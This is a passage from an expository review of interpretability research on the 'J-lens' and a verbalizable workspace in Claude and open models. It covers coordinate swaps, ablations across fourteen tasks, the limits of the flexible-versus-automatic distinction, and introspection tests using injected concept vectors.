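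For another word, "comfortable", the swap didn't work at any layer. The word first reached the lens's top five at layer 23, after information about it had already passed to the later tokens. Someone who tried only layer 12 or layer 23 would have wrongly concluded that the model did not depend on these words. Swapping at every position, as Gurnee and colleagues do, makes this mistake less likely, but the lens still has to provide a usable vector early enough.

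The J-lens vector may also be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues offer this as one of two explanations for the number words. Claude may represent small numbers along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words, or it may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space. The second explanation can't hold for every task, because swapping number words did change Claude's answer when the researchers asked how long a line of text was.

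Testing the wrong vector can make it seem that a model doesn't use information that it does use. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) provides an example. It examines how language models select the value that belongs to a given mental space, which in linguistics is a setting, such as a belief or a hypothetical, in which something can be true without being true in reality. Directions that the researchers constructed by hand were no better at changing this selection than random vectors of the same length. But when they trained a subspace to change it, one or two dimensions were enough for a success rate of at least 0.9 in Qwen2.5-3B.

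Because J-lens vectors are averages, they can also miss things. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the largest Jacobians are concentrated at a small share of position pairs, and proposes building the lens from only those pairs, treating the rest as noise. Ostrow (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, argues that the lens favours directions in which a small disturbance grows strongly and coherently as it passes through the network. When he varied a feature's coherence in a toy transformer, the lens's response changed as his theory predicted. If he is right, the lens would tend to miss features whose effects are less coherent, even if the model relies on them.

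An intervention can also fail because the model has another copy of the information, or can make one. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the J-lens to two models that run the same layers several times within a forward pass. In one test, removing a single direction seemed to have no causal effect, but removing ten had one. One of the models, Ouro, tends to reconstruct the original content in each loop, so an intervention has to continue through every remaining loop. Intervening in only one loop would cause little change, even though the model depends on that content throughout.

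A lens can also miss content for reasons unrelated to the model's computation. Wang and Reid first fitted a lens that translated Ouro's activations into its final output, and for three of the four loops it showed only punctuation. When they fitted a separate lens for the end of each loop, they found meaningful words from the second loop onwards.

A true bypass is the best explanation only when the other explanations are unlikely. The most useful check is a positive control, which applies the same vectors, at the same strength and layers, to a task that the swap should affect. If swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes the language that Claude names but leaves its continuation of the passage in Spanish, the vector is not useless and the swap is strong enough to have some effect. Redundancy is harder to exclude, because the model may have two routes to the continuation, one through the J-space,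 and either might be sufficient.

### What a successful swap can hide

A swap can create an activation that the model would never produce by itself. After "French" replaces "Spanish", for example, the J-space contains "French" while most of the activation still encodes a Spanish text. Researchers call these activations off-manifold, because natural activations fill only part of the space of possible vectors. The model might process them with circuits it doesn't normally use for the task. Doubling the strength of the swap makes this more likely. In the worked example, doubling would turn the amounts (1.7, 0.5) into (−0.7, 2.9), although the J-space doesn't allow negative amounts.

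A common control is to add a random vector of the same length as the real intervention and check that it doesn't have the same effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses this control in a model with 2,048 dimensions, where a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the one under test, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√2048, or 0.02.

A random vector of equal length would be too lenient a control for J-lens vectors. In Claude's workspace layers, MLP blocks respond up to about ten times as strongly to a J-lens vector as to a random one, so the random vector disturbs the model much less. A fairer control would swap two J-lens vectors unrelated to the question, such as those for "violin" and "river", and check that the answer about legs is still 8. The two-hop test requires the new answer to be correct for the target, which already rules out most effects of general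 damage. However, the swap could still happen to produce the correct answer through an unusual route.

A direction can also influence a model's output without the model using it to work something out. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) looks in the J-space for role-filler binding, which is information about who or what fills each role, such as who owes money to whom. In two of three models, pushing activations along certain directions had a narrow but real effect on the model's output about roles. But intervening on the same directions at the same places did not change how the models assigned the roles. The positive controls did respond, and the study included other checks to rule out a poor estimate of the directions, the lens, or one unusual model as the cause of the null result. This supports the suspicion that the J-space contains concepts without the relations between them.

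The training method that succeeded with mental spaces searches for a subspace that changes the answer, and it may find one that the model doesn't normally use. This is less of a risk with the J-lens, because its vectors are derived from ordinary text and don't depend on which question the researchers will ask.

### Tests on open models

Outside researchers have repeated parts of this work on models with public parameters. Nanda replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and also reports a preliminary new finding. When the model reads an ambiguous sentence, tokens such as Chinese characters for "what does this mean" seem to become active and affect how it processes the sentence. If this holds up, the J-space contains the names of things and also something like instructions for interpreting text.

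Wang and Reid ran eleven kinds of causal experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B and the looped models Ouro and Huginn. They conclude that all three have a workspace whose contents affect report and reasoning. But the success rate of swaps on two-hop questions ranged from 6% to 52% across the three models, compared with 54% to 70% in the Claude models. Swapping the same vector in many different questions succeeded in 13% to 42% of cases, compared with 40% in Claude.

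The looped models have only 2.6 and 3.5 billion parameters, so size could explain some of the variation, as could the loops or the fit of the lens. Huginn's results also show that success on one test doesn't guarantee success on another that looks similar. Huginn output the new word 98% of the time when the researchers redirected something it had computed, but it failed in all 97 trials when they injected a concept and asked it to report that concept. Ouro could report injected concepts. Its training requires the state at the end of every loop to be translatable into words, whereas Huginn's training requires this only of the final output.

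Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the insides of language models, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B. Its developers noticed that swaps in smaller models were easy to overdo and worked better over fewer layers. This suggests another reason to be cautious when comparing success rates, since a swap that uses Anthropic's settings could fail in a small model because the intervention is too strong.

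The LessWrong forum post *J lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports the clearest negative result. Its author, a self-described beginner, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two early OpenAI models, with 124 and 355 million parameters. The J-lens was worse at identifying the model's next token in all 11 layers tested in the smaller model. In the larger model, it was clearly worse in 22 of 23 layers and nearly equal in the other, where it ranked the correct token 221st and the logit lens ranked it 220th. The author checked the code against exact calculations, and refitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 gave much the same result.

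The J-lens's loss at next-token prediction doesn't contradict Anthropic's findings, because it also did worst at this in Claude. Its loss at predicting the tokens one to five places further on is more surprising, since looking beyond the next word is supposed to be its strength. GPT-2 may be an unfavourable case, as the logit lens works unusually well on it. The post looks only at readouts of upcoming words and includes no swaps. It therefore casts doubt on how well the J-lens reads small models, but doesn't test whether those models reason through a J-space.

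## Which tasks depend on the J-space and which do not

One way to find out what a model needs the J-space for is to keep the text the same and change only the task. If an intervention changes the answer to one question but not another, the first question serves as a positive control for the second. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports several experiments of this kind, along with a broader test in which the researchers removed the most active J-space content at every position and measured how well Claude could still do fourteen tasks.

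### One passage and four tasks

The Spanish passage was one of eight whose language was obvious but never named. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude four kinds of task for each passage: naming the language, answering a question that depended on the language, continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage switched languages partway through. They ran each task normally and then with a coordinate swap that exchanged the true language for another.

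On essentially every trial, the answers to the naming question and to the other questions that depended on the language changed to match the swap. When "French" replaced "Spanish", Claude's answer for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, the word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. None of these answers is the name of a language, so the swap did more than make Claude output the word "French". The continuations hardly changed, and Claude still detected the foreign sentence.

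The name of the language appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all four tasks, so no one could tell from the readout alone which tasks depended on the J-space.

The foreign-sentence result is weaker evidence than it looks that the task doesn't depend on the J-space. In the published example, a French sentence interrupts a Spanish passage. A coordinate swap works in both directions, so applying it to the whole passage would mark the Spanish text as French and the French sentence as Spanish. One sentence would still differ from the rest, so even a model that relied entirely on the J-space should answer "yes". The paper describes the swap as covering the question tokens, which may mean that it left the passage alone. In that case, Claude could have compared the languages in the unaltered passage. A better test would overwrite "Spanish" with "French" everywhere, so that the J-space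 no longer marked any difference.

If the swap didn't change the J-space at the earlier positions in the passage, the model could also have used "Spanish" from there to continue the text. It could have used the same information to name the language, yet that answer changed to "French". The model therefore seems to get the language from different places for the two tasks, though the place it uses for the continuation may still be in the J-space.

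### Counting characters without number words

In a second experiment, the swap covered every position. Claude read eleven short passages with lines of roughly fixed width. It had to continue the text with suitable line breaks, say how many characters a line contained, or give the first letter of that number. It did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial.

In one example, Claude broke the line at about the right column while no numbers appeared at the top of the readout. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared at twenty positions and Claude answered "46". When they asked for the count's first letter, numbers appeared at even more positions and Claude answered "F". Swapping every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties changed these answers to "65" and "S" but did not move the line break.

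The exact counterpart of 46 is 66, so the answer "65" suggests that the J-space contains only an approximate count. In a related test, the readout for a line of 40 characters included 39, 41 and 43 as well as "forty". Claude never had to output a number to answer the first-letter question, so the swap wouldn't have produced an "S" if the vectors only made Claude more likely to say "sixty-five".

The failed swap by itself is weak evidence about line breaks, because hardly any numbers were active and so there was little to swap. The better evidence is that Claude broke its lines correctly without numbers in the readout. Researchers could test whether a count in the J-space can influence line breaks at all by adding a vector for "sixty-five" while Claude continues the text and checking whether the breaks move.

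An earlier study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps count when it continues text with a fixed line width. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and represents the total as a position on a curve that occupies only a few dimensions of the activation. Different features respond to different stretches of the curve, much as different place cells in an animal's brain fire when the animal is in different places.

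Next, attention heads "twist" the curve to estimate how much room is left on the line. A circle gives a simplified picture of how this could work. Let the count n be a point on the circle:

p(n) = (cos θn, sin θn)

A head can rotate this point by the angle for d characters, using a rotation matrix R, and compare the result with the point for the line width w:

p(w) · R p(n) = cos θ(w − n − d)

This is largest when exactly d characters remain. Heads with different values of d can therefore estimate the remaining space together, without subtracting in words.

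The model then has to decide whether the next word fits. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found that it arranges its estimates of the space left and the next word's length at right angles, which makes the decision simple because a straight line can separate the words that fit from those that don't. They confirmed the mechanism by intervening on it, and found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the counting.

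This process doesn't need the word "forty-six". The count goes to a few specialised heads, so it may not need the common format. Sonnet 4.5 may count differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but other models may have similar circuits. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) looks for the count in four open models. It presents results for layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, layer 6 of Pythia 410M, and layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, all within roughly the first quarter of the network. If Sonnet counts equally early, it will have the count before the workspace layers begin, and will only need to translate it into number words when a question requires it.

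Dehaene and Naccache regard this as a neat demonstration that information can pass from automatic to accessible processing on demand. Nobody has yet identified the mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues suspect something like attentional selection, but say they have studied what the J-space contains and not how it gets there.

### Using a property without naming it

Claude also uses properties of grammar and style without their names appearing in the readout. Besides the adjective example, Gurnee and colleagues tested passages that differed in tense, British or American spelling, formality, tone, and whether the next clause had to be singular or plural. Before each passage, they asked Claude either to predict the next word or to name the property.

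When Claude had to predict the next word, its predictions matched the property of the passage every time, such as "colour" for the British passage, so it must have been using the property. But the property's name appeared in the J-space at few or no positions in the passage, compared with several when Claude had to name the property.

The naming question may have activated related words, as a list of animals activated the names of animals Claude hadn't read yet. A question about parts of speech could make "noun" and "verb" more active along with "adjective". Counting how often the wrong labels appeared would show how much of the effect this explains. The researchers also didn't swap or remove anything, so the experiment shows when a label becomes readable but not whether the answer depends on it.

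Another experiment used instructions to try to change the content of the J-space. Before reading a piece of JavaScript, Claude was told to imagine that it was written in Python. It was also told to treat a present-tense sentence as past tense, a noun as a verb, or a lower-case word as capitals. The experiment used 24 texts for each of the four changes.

The researchers took two measurements while Claude read the text. One was the activity of the J-lens vectors that named the imagined property, such as "python". The other came from a probe based on the average difference between activations for real Python and real JavaScript, with its J-space component removed. They expressed both as z-scores:

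z = (value with the instruction − average without it) / standard deviation without it

The instruction typically raised the J-lens measure by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one. Texts that really had the property moved the probe by three to six. Conversely, a real past-tense sentence raised the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the word list.

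The rise in "python" may not show imagination, because the instruction contains the word. In another of the paper's tests, mentioning a concept put it in the readout nearly as often as telling Claude to concentrate on it. This doesn't affect the probe result, which indicates that Claude still encoded the code as JavaScript.

The experiment also helps with the worry that coordinate swaps can leave a model in a state it would never reach by itself. An ordinary instruction produced a similar mismatch, with "python" in the J-space and JavaScript in the rest of the activation. An interesting follow-up would be to have Claude continue the code in this state and see which language it uses.

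### Naming a concept and avoiding it

Gurnee and colleagues based another pair of tasks on the exclusion tests used with people. Each prompt implied a concept without naming it, such as France in a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Claude had to name that country in one task and a different country in the other.

The experiment used the 63 prompts on which Claude gave the implied answer with a probability of at least 85% when it had to name the concept and at most 15% when it had to avoid it. The concept's J-lens vector was then removed from either the early workspace layers (38% to 54% of the model's depth) or the late ones (75% to 92%).

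Removing the vector from the late layers made Claude less likely to say "France" in both conditions. Removing it from the early layers had little effect when Claude was supposed to name the country, but made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid the name. Claude apparently uses the early representation to work out what not to say. Without it, the croissants and the Louvre still lead Claude toward "France", but Claude no longer suppresses that answer.

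The researchers had selected prompts with low failure rates, so almost any disturbance might have made failures more common. To check this, they repeated the test with an equally large change along the vector for another concept of the same kind, such as a different country. This raised the failure rate only slightly.

Even a simple report therefore depends on the J-space in some layers and not in others. If Claude loses "France" early on, it may be able to infer the country again from the sentence in time to name it. To avoid naming France, Claude has to identify the country and then choose a different one, which leaves less time to recover. This would explain the result, but the experiment didn't track whether the concept returned.

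### Removing the ten most active vectors

These experiments each changed one piece of information. To see what the J-space does more generally, the researchers found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position and removed them over a range of layers. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix V, the operation is:

h′ = h − VV⁺h

In the coordinate swap example, h was (2, 0.4, 5) and the two vectors were (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The swap changed h to (1.52, 1.36, 5), whereas ablating both vectors leaves (0, 0, 5). Ablation therefore also erases anything else the model encodes in the plane of those two vectors.

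The researchers did not ablate the ten words that the undisturbed model was most likely to output, because doing so might have stopped Claude from saying an answer it had already worked out. They used three strengths of ablation (light, medium and heavy), which differed in the range of layers ablated.

Claude normally answered the two-hop questions almost perfectly, but under heavy ablation of the J-space its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The ablation affected its predictions on ordinary text much less, changing them relatively little at most positions. Where they did change, the correct word often depended on the wider context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Claude still wrote fluently, but its predictions became more generic.

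Of the fourteen tasks, five held up even under heavy ablation: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage), judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, and picking the odd one out. Seven fell well below the level of an unablated Haiku 4.5, a smaller model: the two-hop questions, TriviaQA (general knowledge questions without answer options), translation, summarising, completing analogies, decoding Caesar ciphers (which shift each letter along the alphabet), and writing sonnets. The remaining two used the same school maths problems, from GSM8K, and Claude did much better under ablation when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly.

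Gurnee and colleagues suggest that when Claude writes out its working, it writes down what it would otherwise have to carry in the J-space. This is plausible, since the model can read back what it has written. Their ablation method may also have helped, because a number that Claude is about to write is likely to be among the words they spared.

A task may still use the J-space even if performance survives the ablation, because the ablation removed at most ten of the about 25 J-lens vectors typically active at a position. The model can also rebuild some of what it loses in layers beyond the affected range. Comparing tasks is therefore more informative than looking at any single score. The same ablation left MMLU performance almost unchanged but ruined performance on the two-hop questions.

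| Task | Is the information in the readout? | Effect of the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Name a passage's language | Yes | Answer follows the swap |
| Name an author, greeting or currency for that language | Yes | Answer follows the swap |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Little or no change |
| Notice a foreign sentence | Yes | Little or no change |
| Break lines at a fixed width | Almost never | Line break stays in place |
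| Give a line's length | Yes | "46" becomes "65" |
| Give the first letter of the length | Yes, at more positions | "F" becomes "S" |
| Predict a word that depends on grammar or style | At few or no positions | Not tested |
| Name the grammatical or stylistic property | At several positions | Not tested |
| Imagine that JavaScript is Python | "Python" rises | No internal intervention; the instruction barely moves the probe |
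| Name an implied concept | Not reported | Early ablation has little effect; late ablation makes the word less likely |
| Avoid an implied concept | Not reported | Early ablation makes failures about five times as likely; late ablation makes them rarer |
| Two-hop questions | Yes, the intermediate | Heavy ablation cuts accuracy to nearly zero |
| MMLU, SQuAD, sentiment, acceptability, odd one out | Not reported | Scores stay at or near normal |
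| TriviaQA, translation, summarising, analogies, ciphers, sonnets | Not reported | Scores fall well below Haiku 4.5 |
| GSM8K, with and without written steps | Not reported | Much more robust with written steps |

### Where "flexible versus automatic" fits badly

Gurnee and colleagues summarise these results as showing that flexible tasks need the J-space and automatic ones don't, and Dehaene and Naccache interpret them similarly. This distinction describes the language and line-length experiments well, but it is harder to apply to factual recall.

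One-step recall isn't automatic by the paper's definition, although the paper gives it as an example of an automatic task. Completing "the capital of France is" takes only one step, and most of the country swaps changed the answer. Claude's score on TriviaQA also fell sharply, though part of the fall may be because some trivia questions take more than one step.

Perhaps the J-space can influence recall without being necessary for it. If the rest of the activation still represents France, the model might answer "Paris" after an ablation removes France from the J-space, but "Beijing" after a swap replaces it with China. Wang and Reid found results consistent with this in open models. When they removed the vector for the concept that a prompt was about, Qwen 3.6 27B still gave its original answer 72% of the time, Ouro 71%, and Huginn 61%. Removing an unrelated word's vector never changed the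 answer. The models may depend on the J-space more than these figures suggest, because removing a single direction can miss part of the effect.

Claude's poor score on TriviaQA may also depend on where it looks up facts. In the Michael Jordan example, a model retrieves "basketball" at the name, well before it needs to say the word. "Basketball" isn't a likely next word at that position, so the ablation wouldn't spare it. The model could have recalled the fact without the J-space and then lost it before the end of the question. In that case, the low score would show that Claude keeps recalled facts in the J-space, but not that it needs the J-space to recall them.

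Arithmetic is hard to classify because one calculation can contain both processing that depends on the J-space and processing that does not. The researchers traced how Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by following the influence of J-lens vectors from layer to layer and then swapping them. The values 21, 42 and 49 appeared, as did "doubled", which suggests that the model combined the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

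Two further swaps inserted the same number, 63, at different stages of the calculation. Replacing 42 with 63 made Claude much more likely to answer 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 made it much more likely to answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The number's effect depended on its place in the calculation, as expected if Claude was using the intermediate results and not just pushing them towards the output.

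But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, and the researchers concluded that Claude does the first addition outside the J-space. Swapping the 7 had a partial effect on the final addition. It's hard to see why one addition in a sum would be automatic and another flexible. The first addition may also use the J-space after all, because the researchers made swaps only in the upper half of the network. If Claude had already added 4 and 17 before those layers, changing them there would have made no difference.

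Gurnee and colleagues suggest a more precise criterion, that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever circuit the context calls for. Given a country, the model may need its capital, language or continent, depending on the question, so recalling these facts would need the J-space even though it takes one step. In line breaking, the count always goes to the same circuit, so it would not need the J-space. When a model adds 4 and 17, the sum, 21, goes to whatever operation comes next, while 4 and 17 may go straight to an addition circuit.

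This criterion fits more of the results than "flexible versus automatic" does, but it is difficult to apply in advance because someone would need to know which circuits a task uses before they could tell whether the context selects among them. The researchers accept that they can't yet predict whether a given computation will use the J-space. It would also be circular to define automatic tasks as those that survive interference with the J-space and then count their survival as a discovery.

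### When the task supplies the answer

The results of the fourteen tasks may partly reflect how Claude has to answer. The five robust tasks mostly supply the answer or a small set of labels. MMLU lists the options, SQuAD's passage contains the answer, odd-one-out questions include the correct word, and the sentiment and acceptability tasks need only a label. For most of the tasks where performance fell, Claude had to produce an answer that the prompt didn't contain.

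In three pairs of similar tasks, the task that supplies the answer does not depend on the J-space, but the other does. MMLU and TriviaQA both test knowledge, but only MMLU lists the possible answers. Odd-one-out questions and analogies both require comparing the meanings of words, but only analogies require producing a new word. Finding an answer in a passage and summarising the passage both require understanding the text, but only the first has an answer that can be copied from the text.

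Choosing from a short list should be more resistant to damage of any kind. Suppose that each possible answer gets a score that varies randomly with a standard deviation of one, that the correct answer scores d higher on average than the others, and that the model picks the highest score. With m wrong answers, the probability of being right is:

P = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)^m dx

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. If d is 5, the model is right 99.9% of the time when there are three wrong options and 86% when there are 10,000. If damage lowers d to 3, these figures fall to 96% and 21%. The damage is the same in both cases, but someone reading the scores might conclude that it affected only the open question.

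The ablation procedure may add to this difference. In a multiple-choice question, the letters of all four options are probably among the ten most likely outputs just before the answer, so the researchers would have left their vectors intact there. The same is probably true of "positive" and "negative" in a sentiment task. In an open question, the procedure protects the first token of a likely answer only where the model is about to say it.

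Answer length could also matter. If each token has a 99% chance of being correct under the ablation, a 100-token text has only a 37% chance of containing no errors, while a multiple-choice answer is a single letter. But the maths problems count against length as a general explanation, because Claude did better on them when it wrote a longer answer. Answer format doesn't easily explain those results either, because the final answer is a number whether the response is long or short.

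The experiments with a fixed text provide further evidence that the format of the answer doesn't alone determine whether a task depends on the J-space. A swap hardly changes how the model continues a Spanish passage, even though the continuation can use any word in the vocabulary, but it does change the model's answer for the first letter of a line's length, which has only 26 possible values.

A decision can depend on the J-space even when there are only two possible answers. In another example, Claude read a series of past choices between A and B that ended in A, and learned that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to decide whether to repeat its last choice or switch, and answer with a single letter. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the readout. When the researchers swapped them, Claude's answer changed from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the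 sad one.

Open-ended writing can also survive some ablation. When the researchers removed ten vectors from the first third of the workspace layers, the quality of Claude's short stories fell only modestly. This ablation was narrower than the heaviest one in the fourteen tasks, so the stories and the sonnets aren't directly comparable. But sonnets need rhymes, and Claude kept its planned rhyme in the J-space in the couplet about the soldier. Sonnets may be vulnerable because they require planning, not because they are open-ended.

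Answer format probably explains some of the difference between MMLU and TriviaQA, but not why a swap changes the answer to a question about a passage's language without changing the continuation. Researchers could measure the effect of format by asking the same questions in both formats under the same ablation, giving TriviaQA questions four options and removing the options from MMLU questions. If Claude's scores depended on the format and not the subject matter, the ablation results would reflect the difficulty of producing an answer more than the kind of thinking behind it.

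## What a model can say about its own processing

People can ask a language model about the content of its processing ("What are you thinking about?") or about the process itself ("How did you add those numbers?"). A model can report content by translating an active representation into a word. To describe the process accurately, it would also need some record of the steps it took, and a network can carry out a calculation without keeping one.

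### What counts as introspection

A model's fluent description of its own processing is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts and can imitate it. To address this, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injects a known concept into a model's activations and asks the model about its internal state. Lindsey can then check the answer against the injected concept.

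Lindsey counts a description as introspective only if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different description. A model that describes itself as a transformer is accurate, but the description may not be grounded, because the model may have learned it in training. The state must influence the description internally, so a model doesn't qualify if it infers from its own strange replies that someone has manipulated it. Finally, before the model describes the state, it must have an internal representation of being in that state, which Lindsey calls a metacognitive representation.

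To see why Lindsey adds the last condition, suppose researchers stimulate a model's representation of "love" while asking what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", as most answers would, and then add "love" because the stimulation made it the most likely next word. The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model didn't recognise its state until it finished the sentence. Lindsey tests for metacognitive representations indirectly, by asking the model whether it notices an injected thought. He uses this question because being more likely to say "love" isn't enough to make the model answer "yes".

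### Injected thoughts

To get a vector c for a word such as "bread", Lindsey records the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words. In the test itself, he adds this vector to the model's activation h at one layer:

h′ = h + s × c(bread)

Here s is the injection strength. The model is told in the prompt that researchers may have injected a thought, and is asked whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The injection starts just before the line that opens the trial and continues throughout the reply.

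In one example, Lindsey made the vector from text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 immediately said that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought, and linked it to loudness or shouting. The timing matters because the model hadn't yet written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. It also called the thought "overly intense", but Lindsey warns that details like this may be embellishments. The experiment can confirm only that the model detected something and identified it correctly.

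*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* covers nine production Claude models, of which Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the newest at the time, did best. With 50 randomly chosen words, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with no injection, the production models never claimed to detect a thought. A model that raised false alarms 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 100 trials, so the actual rate could be slightly above zero, but false alarms can't explain the 20%.

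These figures resemble those of the cautious observer in the earlier signal detection example, who reported few of the real flashes but would have done well in a forced choice. The comparison is rough because Opus 4.1 also had to name the concept. Still, it suggests that a model could have the information and fail to report most injections in this test because it is reluctant to claim an unusual experience.

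Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models detected injected concepts at moderate rates, with no false alarms, across varied prompts. Results were strongest when the model answered as the assistant it had been trained to be. A LessWrong post with the same title reports that models did substantially better after researchers suppressed their tendency to refuse requests. In Lindsey's study, some model variants trained to refuse less often had many more false alarms, as one would expect if they were simply more willing to say yes. But three of these variants also named injected concepts much more often than they raised false alarms. None of the base models, which had been trained only to predict text, detected injected concepts more often than it raised false alarms.

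Lindsey also checked whether the injected vectors just make a model more likely to say yes. He injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the model would normally answer no, and it didn't say yes any more often. The vector could also have made the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought might have been the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

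A model can detect an injection without identifying it correctly. Opus 4.1 noticed no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length it noticed them on 9 of 100 trials. When Lindsey injected random vectors or reversed concept vectors, the models named things such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", with no obvious pattern. They may have correctly detected a disturbance and then made up what it was about. Correctly reporting an injection is therefore not evidence that a model has also identified what was injected.

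Models also appear to do much better when the prompt tells them what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 replies suggested introspection.

Training can help too. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes training DeepSeek-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to report injected concepts. The model correctly identified an injected thought about a volcano that it had never encountered in training, so it had evidently learned something more general than a list of answers. However, it might have learned to translate any unusually strong vector into a word without representing the thought as its own, so this success doesn't establish that it meets Lindsey's last condition.

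### Where the reported word comes from

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a version of this protocol to investigate which representations the model relies on. The researchers first began Sonnet 4.5's reply for it with a claim that it had detected an injected thought. Although they had injected nothing, the model's most likely next word was "elephant". This may be because "elephant" was already near the top of the J-lens readout at the comma after "If so" in the user's message.

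The researchers then injected single J-lens vectors into the user's message, and the model named the injected concept in most trials. When they injected "lightning", for example, the model said it had detected lightning but didn't use the word anywhere else in its reply. This counts against the idea that the vector simply makes the model more likely to say the word. But they measured the answer at the quotation mark where the model was about to name a concept, so the experiment tests which concept the model names more than whether it notices one.

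A false detection can also be partly correct. In the elephant case, the model would have been wrong that someone had injected a thought, but "elephant" was active in its J-space. Lindsey found that "apple" and "elephant" were the most common false detections in one variant of Opus 4, and some of those answers may also have reflected concepts that were active without being injected.

The J-space typically holds only 6–7% of the variance of a full concept vector like the ones Lindsey injected. Gurnee and colleagues ran a test in which the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They swapped either the vector's J-space component or the remainder, and compared each with swapping pure J-lens vectors.

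| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% of trials |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 0% |

The researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. If a component holds 6.5% of a vector's variance, its length is about √0.065, or 25%, of the whole vector's length, while the remainder's is about 97%. Rescaling therefore made the J-space component nearly four times larger relative to the remainder than it is in the original vector. The 59% and 5% measure how strongly each part affects the report at equal size, not how much each contributes in the original vector.

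The clamping result is more informative because it concerns how the concept reaches the model's report. When clamping kept the concept out of the J-space, even the remainder's small effect disappeared. The injected-thought test gave almost the same result. The J-space component produced reports nearly as often as pure J-lens vectors did. The remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength, and hardly any with clamping. Switching off the attention heads that broadcast J-space content also made these reports much rarer.

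Other research suggests that a model can hold the same fact in both a reportable and an unreportable form. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey, who found that models represent a person's name or traits in one format while the text is discussing that person and in another format afterward. When asked about these facts, the models could use only the format for the current person.

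### Thoughts that nobody injected

Injection gives the researcher control over the content, but the resulting state is artificial. A more natural test is to ask a model to think of an item without revealing it. The model might choose an item immediately, or only when it has to answer, in which case it would be wrong to say it had been thinking of that item all along. Gurnee and colleagues tried seven such prompts. While the post-trained model read the request, the item it later named was already at or near the top of the J-lens readout, which was typically not true of the base model. The post-trained model seems to have already made a choice that it could report, although seven prompts are few and the researchers didn't intervene on the early representation.

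Another experiment bears on whether a model represents its own thinking. Researchers asked Claude to copy a sentence without thinking about a particular concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept appeared in the J-space on nearly every trial, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" also appeared on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither appeared in either model when the instruction was to think about the concept.

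"Damn" looks like a reaction to failing to suppress the thought of the bridge. If so, the model must represent what it was thinking as well as the bridge itself. But the instruction alone might produce these words, since people often fail when told not to think of something and the model may have learned to expect this. The researchers therefore call their interpretation speculative. Comparing trials where suppression succeeded with trials where it failed would help decide between these explanations, but suppression almost never succeeded with these prompts.

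### Descriptions of experience

Claude sometimes describes its own processing in the language of experience. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to narrate their stream of consciousness while removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position in the first third of the workspace layers. The replies stayed fluent but became detached and mechanical. A language model grader found far less experiential language in them, while equally large disturbances along other directions had little effect. Before the vectors were removed, "thinking" was among the top ten words in 58% of readouts from these layers, and "feeling" in 17%.

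Claude's descriptions of itself lost experiential language when researchers ablated the J-space, but this isn't evidence that Claude had been reporting on experiences of its own. The ablation had the same effect when the researchers asked Claude to describe other people, such as someone opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years. Those descriptions turned into something like event logs. Experiential language also became rarer in the short stories that Claude wrote under the ablation. The J-space therefore supports rich descriptions of experience in general, not only Claude's descriptions of itself.

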